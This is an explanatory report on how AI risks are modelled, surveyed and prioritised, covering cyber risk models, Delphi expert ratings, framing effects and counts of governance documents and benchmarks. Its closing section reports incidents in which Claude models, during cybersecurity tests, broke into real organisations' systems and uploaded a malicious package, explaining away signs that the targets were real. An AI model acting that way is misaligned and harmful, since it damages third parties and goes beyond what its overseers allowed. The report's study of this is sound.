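For a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues took their numbers from government and police statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, and one expert reviewed each model. No direct data exist on how much AI would change each factor, so they chose two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. They asked people to suppose that an AI system could solve a certain task, and to estimate what attackers could do with that system.

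Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts made estimates for only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers then ran simulations that drew values at random from each expert's range, to get a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

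In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI can help write personalized emails and gather information about victims. The largest contributor among the four factors varied by model, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. If that result holds up, a company that tests only whether its AI makes attacks more likely to succeed could miss much of the danger, because AI can also attract more attackers or increase the damage.

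The expected loss *fell* in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. This is only weak evidence that AI hinders attackers. The simulated experts expected unreliable AI tools to cause attackers some difficulty, but they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the original data, which lowered the averages.

Only the ransomware model for small businesses has estimates from both human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be over ten times as large. The risk estimates from the eight models without human input may therefore be considerably too low.

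Human experts were not very consistent either. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and recommend them only for relative comparisons, such as which risks to address first. They also hope that publishing specific figures will help experts find exactly where they disagree. Some of the results are already out of date. The "state of the art" in the risk models is AI from October 2025, which could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and current systems are far better at hacking. The team also estimated the risk from AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. Those estimates were significantly higher and are probably more relevant now.

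### Harms that interact and accumulate

The nine models cover related attacks separately. For example, one covers criminals who steal login details and sell them to buyers, who may then carry out the ransomware attacks covered by another. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models in the future. Philosophers and AI researchers have described interactions on a much larger scale, but have not quantified them.

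*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that AI will cause several kinds of ordinary harm, that together these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the assumptions behind most stories of a sudden AI takeover.

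The second part matters most. The worked example in an earlier section showed how much harm coinciding disasters can cause, but it assumed that they made one another worse without explaining why. The reason Bales gives is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with all the others. This could happen in four ways, and the evidence for them varies.

- **Overload.** Responding to one crisis uses up staff, money and attention. In Britain, Covid left health services with little spare capacity at its peak. This is probably the best supported of the four, although it shows only that capacity can run out, not that AI would exhaust it.
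- **Unrest.** Job losses and inequality could turn people against the state and weaken it. Historical work by Peter Turchin, and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, supports a link between inequality and instability. Whether AI will cause lasting job losses is less certain, since it could also create new kinds of work.
- **Confusion.** Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. AI-written text is already about as persuasive as text by humans, but Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on elections by early 2025.
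- **Indifference.** Wealthy people with private hospitals and gated communities might not notice the damage, or might have little reason to fix it. The support here is mostly a plausible argument about incentives.

Harms can also offset one another. A dramatic AI accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other harms. Bales mentions this but sets it aside because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong. Bales makes a good case that a polycrisis deserves study, which is the paper's only aim, but gives no reason to rank it above or below any other risk.

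The argument casts doubt on ranking takeover and everyday harms as competing priorities. Bales points out that a takeover would be easier in a society that already struggled to recognize dangers and coordinate a response, or had handed AI a lot of power. Work on inequality or disinformation might therefore also reduce the risk of takeover, but a ranking that treats each harm separately would not count that benefit.

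Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another philosopher, distinguishes between *decisive* and *accumulative* existential risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience, until it collapses after an event it could once have survived. According to Bales, Kasirzadeh supports this with fairly abstract systems analysis and an openly speculative picture of the world in 2040. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how likely it is. The distinction is still useful for reading incident reports. If a cyberattack brought down a weakened society, investigators might classify the whole disaster as a cyberattack and leave out the years of decline that made the attack so destructive.

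In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a third mechanism, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part in public life. If AI does more and more of this, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anything breaking down, and each replacement might look like an improvement.

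The first part of this mechanism is easy to believe, because a company that refuses to use cheaper or better AI may lose out to one that does. Bales adds that AI systems may work best when they pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, which are imperfect substitutes for what people value. The later part is much less certain, because people could vote for rules that protect their influence. No society has yet automated most of its work, so researchers have no direct precedent to study. They could at least track the early steps by measuring wages, labor's share of income, and the number of important decisions that organizations leave to AI.

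### Missing paths, invented numbers and easy diagrams

Any causal model can omit the path that events actually take. A detailed diagram may hide the gap, since people tend to underrate whatever has been removed from a fault tree. Quantified models have a further problem with new dangers. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If this never happens today, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it to account for AI still gives zero. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working both forward from what a system can do and backward from possible harms. This should catch more paths, though they acknowledge that no method can fully deal with dangers nobody has imagined.

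The numbers are often little more than educated guesses, and the guesses can differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 160 times the skeptical group's 0.12%. Multiplying estimates can also compound their errors. If each of the four factors in the cyber models were twice as high as it should be, the expected loss would be 16 times too high.

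The numbers are still useful. If two remedies act on the same pathway, an error in an earlier step may affect both about equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Comparisons within one model are therefore more reliable than the model's total or comparisons between models from different teams.

Good estimates also take a lot of work. For the ransomware model, each expert had to make and justify 50 estimates per round, over weeks or months. This produced human estimates for one scenario within one category of risk. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that a deep assessment may be impractical for organizations with few staff or an urgent decision. Using simulated experts takes far less work, but they disagree with human experts about quantities, which is a reason not to rely on them yet.

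Even a well-funded model will usually be out of date soon. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to the cyber study, notes that attackers adapt to new defenses, which makes models based on past data obsolete. The cyber models describe in detail how attackers would use AI but mostly leave out how defenders would respond.

Some harms are much easier to model than others, which is perhaps the most serious problem for setting priorities. Murray and colleagues favored attacks that have been common in the past, treated each stage as a simple success or failure, and measured harm only in dollars. These choices are sensible for ransomware but would work badly for a slow loss of public trust, which has no moment of success and no obvious dollar value.

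Feedback loops are also hard to include. The cyber models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows connect causes to effects and cannot form a loop. Yet AI harms might reinforce one another in loops, as Bales notes in passing. For example, disinformation might lead to unemployment, which could leave people alienated and more open to disinformation. Analysts can represent such a loop by repeating the network for each year, but this requires many more estimates. Even Chin describes the pathway to gradual loss of control as steps in a line, despite labelling it non-linear.

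Nobody seems to have measured whether using causal models shifts money or staff toward the risks that are easiest to model. But that would be a natural result if a funder asked applicants for an estimated reduction in risk per dollar and only some could calculate one. The funder could keep a separate list of the risks that nobody has modeled and set aside part of its budget for them.

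## Surveys that ask experts to rate a list of AI risks

Rating a list takes experts far less time than building a causal model of each risk, and it produces a number even for risks that nobody knows how to model. In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the ratings and a selection of the experts' comments. The comments are especially useful because they show how the experts interpreted the headings.

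### How the experts rated the risks

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. It held three rounds, in September, October and November, and 214 experts completed all of them. To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

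For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial losses, privacy and democratic norms. A severe outcome could mean up to 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. A catastrophic one could mean more than 1 million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fitted neither level, because the team had raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot study without filling the gap.

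Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
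| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The severity scores are so close together that the order of the top five means very little.

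The experts also considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks, and the information, finance and national security sectors the most exposed. For nearly all of the risks, they gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so one safeguard on that model could reduce several risks at once.

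### The same harm under two headings

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap, and that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. But they say in their supplementary material that they chose the taxonomy partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, and experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. They list as a limitation that the taxonomy "forced distinct labels" even though some risks overlap or interact.

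The chance of a catastrophe under at least one of these two headings could be as low as 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe also counts as a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, or as high as 42.5%, if none does.

The experts' comments include clear examples of double counting. One expert cited suicides linked to chatbots when rating competitive dynamics, because competition pushes companies to keep users engaged, and another cited such suicides when rating the loss of human agency. Experts mentioned scams in comments on both fraud and false information, although the definition of false information covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently.

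Experts also disagreed about how to rate a risk that leads to other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its effects were "better captured by follow-on risks". Both approaches are reasonable, so a rating for this kind of risk could include all of the harm it leads to or almost none of it.

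The team chose these comments to illustrate a range of reasoning, so they can't show how often double counting happened, but they do show that real experts do it. They also suggest more precisely how lists might hide interactions. These experts saw the interactions and described them well, but the ratings gave them no way to record them.

### From 18 risks to one probability

It would be an easy mistake to calculate from the study's main finding that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. This calculation treats the 18 risks as independent and gives each a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%.

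The calculation assumes the risks are independent, which they almost certainly aren't. Suppose that in one out of five possible futures, perhaps because governance has broken down, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that in the other four none of them can. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 20%. The ratings are about as consistent with this scenario as with independent risks, which give 85%.

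Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability of catastrophic outcomes, which are probably correlated. Most experts rated only some of the risks, so they did not give a full set of estimates to combine. The separate estimates may also be too high, as they were for the lost hunter. The team could have checked for this by asking every expert for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe.

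MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) told readers not to combine the figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Two days later, the University of Queensland's release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reported that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". This is correct as a lower bound, but the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone would justify a higher one. Readers could also easily mistake 10% for an overall estimate, which the experts were not asked to give.

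Even the count of 18 risks above 10% depends on how the list divides them. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If someone split the single risk of weapons and cyberattacks into three risks with a 7% chance each, all three would be below 10%, and the count would fall from 18 to 17, although nothing had become safer. Regulators who set a threshold for each risk therefore need a rule about how finely a company may divide its list.

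### Severity ratings and top concerns

All 272 experts also saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Their answers were so widely spread that only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Next came power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%).

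Some risks ranked very differently on the two questions. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but 8th among the top concerns. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks but not among the five most common concerns.

One possible reason is that only experts who claimed to know about overreliance rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out more, or that experts care about something the severity scale misses. For example, one expert chose overreliance because it develops silently, reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse, but the scale measured how much harm would happen by 2030, not whether anyone could undo it.

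These results are some evidence that people don't pay most attention to vivid risks. Overreliance is one of the least dramatic risks on the list, yet it ranked much higher when experts chose freely. Weapons and cyberattacks, which are much more dramatic, ranked near the top on both questions.

The order of the top concerns also depends on how the list divides topics into headings. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related. If the list had combined them, and everyone who chose either had chosen the combined heading, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both, and it could easily have come first. Splitting a topic can therefore lower its rank in a vote, even though it would raise the topic's share of an evenly divided budget.

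### AI welfare and the missing remedies

The experts rated AI welfare, the risk that AI systems themselves suffer harm, but the researchers left it out of the main figures. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, which many found difficult.

Experts also disagreed about what the AI welfare risk was. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that there was nothing to worry about, but that otherwise AI systems might suffer vastly more than all the animals ever kept in factory farms. Another worried mainly that people would make bad decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems could suffer. An average of such answers wouldn't mean much. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings as a judgment that AI welfare is unimportant. Including a risk in a survey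 doesn't ensure a fair comparison if the rating scale can't measure the harm.

A bigger omission for funders is that the survey didn't ask which remedies would work, how much they would cost or what side effects they might have. Saeri and colleagues say their priorities are based on perceived danger, not on the costs and benefits of addressing each risk.

Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but the chance from power centralization by only about two-fifths. For funders, this is only a hint that competition between developers is easier to fix, because the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence and experts may have imagined quite different policies. Saeri and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a larger drop reflected an easier problem or just a higher starting point.

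### Comparison with forecasting tournaments

The experts' estimates are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The experts' estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

Much of the gap could come from the definitions. One of these tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi threshold. The Delphi scale also counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each could reach that figure by losing a year's work, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Others thought that cybercrime or scams involving AI had already passed the catastrophic level, so for them a catastrophe could be the continuation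 of existing harm. They put that level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years.

A question on the forecasting website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses is closer to the Delphi definition. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with such forecasts, to within a factor of ten. This standard is loose, since an estimate of 10% is within a factor of ten of anything from 1% to 100%.

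The choice of participants matters too. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute and Rose Hadshar later wrote that it included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organizers put the two groups together and offered cash prizes for accuracy, hoping the groups would agree, but they didn't. In the institute's smaller project on AI risk, everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert, while the institute describes the skeptical group as mainly superforecasters.

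Saeri and colleagues chose domain experts because generalists may not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. They acknowledge that domain experts may be less accurate forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Having people rate only their own fields could add to this bias, because someone who has spent years on cyberattacks probably considers them important. If the bias were equally strong in every field, it would raise all the ratings without changing their order, but it could easily be stronger in some fields, which would also change the order.

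### Framing effects in the AI Impacts survey

The research group AI Impacts has found that AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how it asks the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

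Occupations consist largely of tasks, so these dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the group's 2016 survey, had already found a much later date for occupations, with a 50% chance after 122 years. The forecasts are now old, but the gap appeared in all three of the group's surveys.

Grace and colleagues caution that the wording may not explain the whole gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made full automation seem further away, because it requires every occupation to be automatable, even the hardest. Specific examples in a list of risks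 would tend to have the opposite effect, since any one of them is enough to cause a disaster.

Another comparison in the survey is cleaner because both question formats concerned the same event. The researchers asked half of the participants for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

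Each participant also received one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% when the question named "future AI advances" as the cause, but 10% when it named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second cause is narrower, so it can't be more likely. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, but with 1,321 and 661 respondents, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The pattern resembles the Istanbul forecasters' estimates for the diplomatic crisis. Many of these researchers presumably knew the subject well, but their knowledge didn't fully prevent the error.

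Grace and colleagues describe an even larger effect in a related study by Karger and colleagues, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of some other very unlikely events. AI experts may be less easily swayed, but the Delphi format could have affected them in a similar way. People who divided their 100 points evenly among the five levels of harm would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest averages in the Delphi study. With three levels below catastrophic instead of four, an even split would give it 25%. The experts clearly didn't divide their points evenly, since the average severity of the top risks was well above 3, but they may have started from an even split and adjusted too little.

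### Giving the same experts different lists

The Delphi team gave everyone the same 24 headings, and AI Impacts varied the wording of its questions but not how it grouped risks. To measure the effect of grouping directly, researchers could randomly assign experts from the same pool to lists that group the same risks differently.

One group of experts could rate the 24 subdomains and another the seven domains. A third could rate 24 headings with different boundaries, for example separating weapons from cyberattacks and combining the overlapping information risks. All three groups should read the same descriptions of the dangers, so that only the headings differ. Each expert would estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, choose three top concerns and divide an imaginary research budget. If the groups agreed on the overall chance but divided their budgets differently, the headings probably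 affected their priorities but not how dangerous they thought AI was.

The Delphi study was too small to do this well for individual risks. About 84 experts rated weapons and cyberattacks, which gave a 95% interval about 12 percentage points wide. If the team had split those experts between two lists, the groups' estimates would have had to differ by roughly 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The question about top concerns would work better because everyone answered it. With 136 experts per list, a difference of about 10 points in the share choosing a topic would be enough. The menu experiment with charities and books found an effect of 36 points, so a much weaker effect among AI experts should still be detectable.

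The researchers could also keep each group on its own list through all three Delphi rounds. If discussion helps experts correct for the headings, the groups' budgets should become more similar with each round. If the budgets remain just as different, experts who talk only to others with the same list may be reinforcing its effect.

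## Where AI safety work goes and whether it follows the lists

Experts can rate a risk as severe without anyone doing much about it, so researchers have measured where the work goes by counting policy documents, test questions and research papers on each subject. If lists shape this work, the risks that appear on the most lists should also have the most rules and tests. In US policy documents, the risks on the fewest lists do get the least coverage, but the risks on the most lists don't get the most.

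### Risks in policy documents

The largest count comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their April 2026 update, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers over 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. A document got 1 if it didn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly, and 3 if it included explicit measures against it.

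According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five risks that appeared in the most documents were security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five that appeared in the fewest were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization, and environmental harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 684 US federal documents proposed or enacted from January 2020 to January 2026, 49% mention security flaws in AI systems and none mentions AI welfare.

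These figures only partly match the risk lists. Unfair discrimination is the most common subdomain in the MIT repository's frameworks, but it ranks only 12th in the federal documents, at 13%. AI systems pursuing their own goals appear in 49% of frameworks and 6% of documents. The percentages aren't comparable, because frameworks are meant to cover AI risk in general while a bill may deal with a single subject. But if the documents followed the lists, the rankings should be similar. They are similar at the bottom, where multi-agent risks appear in 7% of frameworks and 1% of documents, and AI welfare appears in 3% of frameworks and no documents.

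The match with expert opinion is also uneven. The table shows the five risks that experts in the Delphi study rated as most severe.

| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 or 160 (16% or 23%) | 48 or 62 |
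| Power centralization | 18.0% | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 (13%) | 25 |

Only one of the 684 documents contains detailed measures on power centralization. Over a third mention competitive dynamics, but only 16% of those contain detailed measures on it, perhaps because warning of an AI race is easier than writing a rule that slows one.

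Hung and colleagues report 160 documents on fraud and 112 on cyberattacks and weapons, but their appendix swaps the definitions of the two categories. The error may be only in the appendix. If the model used the swapped definitions, the count for cyberattacks and weapons is 160, not 112, and one of the paper's examples of a gap is about the wrong category. Hung and colleagues point out that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, although experts consider finance extremely vulnerable to fraud. If those documents are about cyberattacks and weapons, 20% is much less surprising.

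Economic and environmental risks have low counts even when combined, so splitting one topic into many doesn't explain them. Power centralization, inequality and job quality, the devaluation of human effort, and environmental harm have 111 mentions in total. Those mentions come from at most 111 documents, about a third of the 332 that mention AI security flaws.

But a risk with a low count may still be regulated. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, which could include competition law for power centralization and environmental law for data centers. Hung and colleagues note that finance and health care, the two sectors with the largest gaps between expert-rated vulnerability and coverage, are already heavily regulated. The count also gives all 684 documents the same weight, so a section of a flood-forecasting law about a hydrology research fellowship counts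 as much as a major executive action.

### How far to trust the coding

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) applied a method based on a language model to over 950 documents. The team chose the model in a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET. A systematic validation study was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative published results from a March 2026 snapshot of the archive.

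The team has also found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the text merely contains language about governance. This affects "governance failure" most. An older version of the team's dashboard, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model misapplied this category so badly that nobody should rely on its high rank. The scoring rules in the later paper try to fix this by counting a document only if it explains how oversight might fail. Governance failure still came second, with 267 documents, and had more documents with detailed measures than any other risk. It seems safer to ignore that result until the validation study is finished.

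Coding errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 332 documents and 9, but they could easily reorder the risks in the middle. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) also supports the finding about economic risks. Franklin scored 21 laws, company policies and other governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed. Franklin was the only scorer, but used a different list of risks and different documents.

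### Test questions and the EU code

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six well-known benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies that the EU code of practice tells companies to consider. Human experts labeled 597 of the benchmarks' 194,955 questions, and the language model that agreed best with the experts labeled the rest. Its agreement with them was good, at 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

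More than half of the questions tested whether a model makes things up, and over a quarter tested for discriminatory bias. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber abilities, and 17 concerned CBRN weapons. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

Prandi and colleagues then assigned these abilities and tendencies to the code's four specified risks, since the code doesn't say which belongs to which.

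| Risk in the EU code | Questions credited | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating or deceiving) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN knowledge) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight) |

The 88.2% for manipulation depends almost entirely on how the researchers defined their categories. They included questions about made-up facts and questions about bias under manipulation. Most of the questions about made-up facts come from MMLU, a general knowledge test, where any wrong answer to a factual question counted as making something up. A geography exam question can therefore count as a test for manipulation. If only questions about manipulating or deceiving people count, the share falls to 0.3%.

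The totals also count some questions more than once. The same 1,353 questions about lawless behavior count toward both CBRN and cyber offence, and make up 85% of the cyber total. The 813 questions on misalignment count toward both manipulation and loss of control, and make up 96% of the loss of control total. Prandi and colleagues found that most of these 813 ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams. A question with two labels relevant to the same risk also counts twice toward that risk. Correcting these problems would make the coverage of the most dangerous abilities look even thinner.

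Companies may still have been testing for them. The researchers chose benchmarks that companies commonly cite in public, plus one newer test. They left out confidential tests by outside evaluators and specialized ones such as SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Anthropic alone later searched 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests for signs that its models had reached the internet. A company can run one task thousands of times, so runs can't be compared directly with questions, but the 31 questions alone would still have given a very wrong idea of how much cyber testing was going on.

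The study also can't show that companies ignored the EU code, because all six benchmarks came out before the code was final in July 2025. A later count of new benchmarks would be a fairer test. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, describes safety benchmarks for the code's risks as still in development.

### Papers, staff and money

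Research papers are harder to compare with a list of risks, because researchers usually organize their work by method. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a review by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them by technical approach. One approach can help with several risks. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might reveal deception, bias or a hidden weakness, so no single severity rating applies to it.

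The numbers also depend on what counts as a relevant safety paper. One version of the IAPS study includes 61 papers and another 80. After looking through the entries in his own area, the researcher Arthur Conmy guessed that the data were fairly noisy (discussion under Stein-Perlman, 2024, *IAPS*).

Definitions can also make an area look neglected. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organizes about 800 links to recent work, but it deliberately leaves out misuse, policy, resilience and AI rights. Anyone who used it to measure neglect would conclude that hardly anybody works on AI-assisted weapons or AI welfare.

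None of these studies counts grants, which would be the most direct evidence of what funders prioritize. Paper counts are a poor substitute, because a paper may have taken one student a month or a large team a year, and much security work produces no paper. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model had become worth stealing. This is one of the largest known shifts of staff toward safety and security, and a count of papers, benchmarks or policy documents would miss it.

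Even this effort had a gap. Anthropic acknowledged that it had missed the safety of its evaluations, especially those that outside companies built.

### One set of incidents, three labels

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* made the gap public on July 30, 2026. Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

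All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the internet connection was open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
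- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it realized the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

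Someone compiling a list of incidents could file these under at least three headings:

| Label | Evidence for it | Remedy it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber capability | The models got into real systems without human help | Filters that block attacks; limits on who can use the model |
| Misaligned behavior | Most of the models explained away signs that the targets were real, or carried on regardless | Changes to training; new tests of behavior |
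| Faulty test setup | The internet was open and the instructions were wrong | Sealed environments, clear limits in the instructions, live monitoring |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated the incidents mainly as a question of how companies secure their tests. Anthropic initially leaned toward the same view, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). By the end of August, it blamed both operational security and the models' behavior. In September, it published a full assessment, concluding that the behavior was misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

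New evidence drove much of this change. Anthropic's first report had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then restarted the model from various points in the run and made it clearer that the internet was real. It usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

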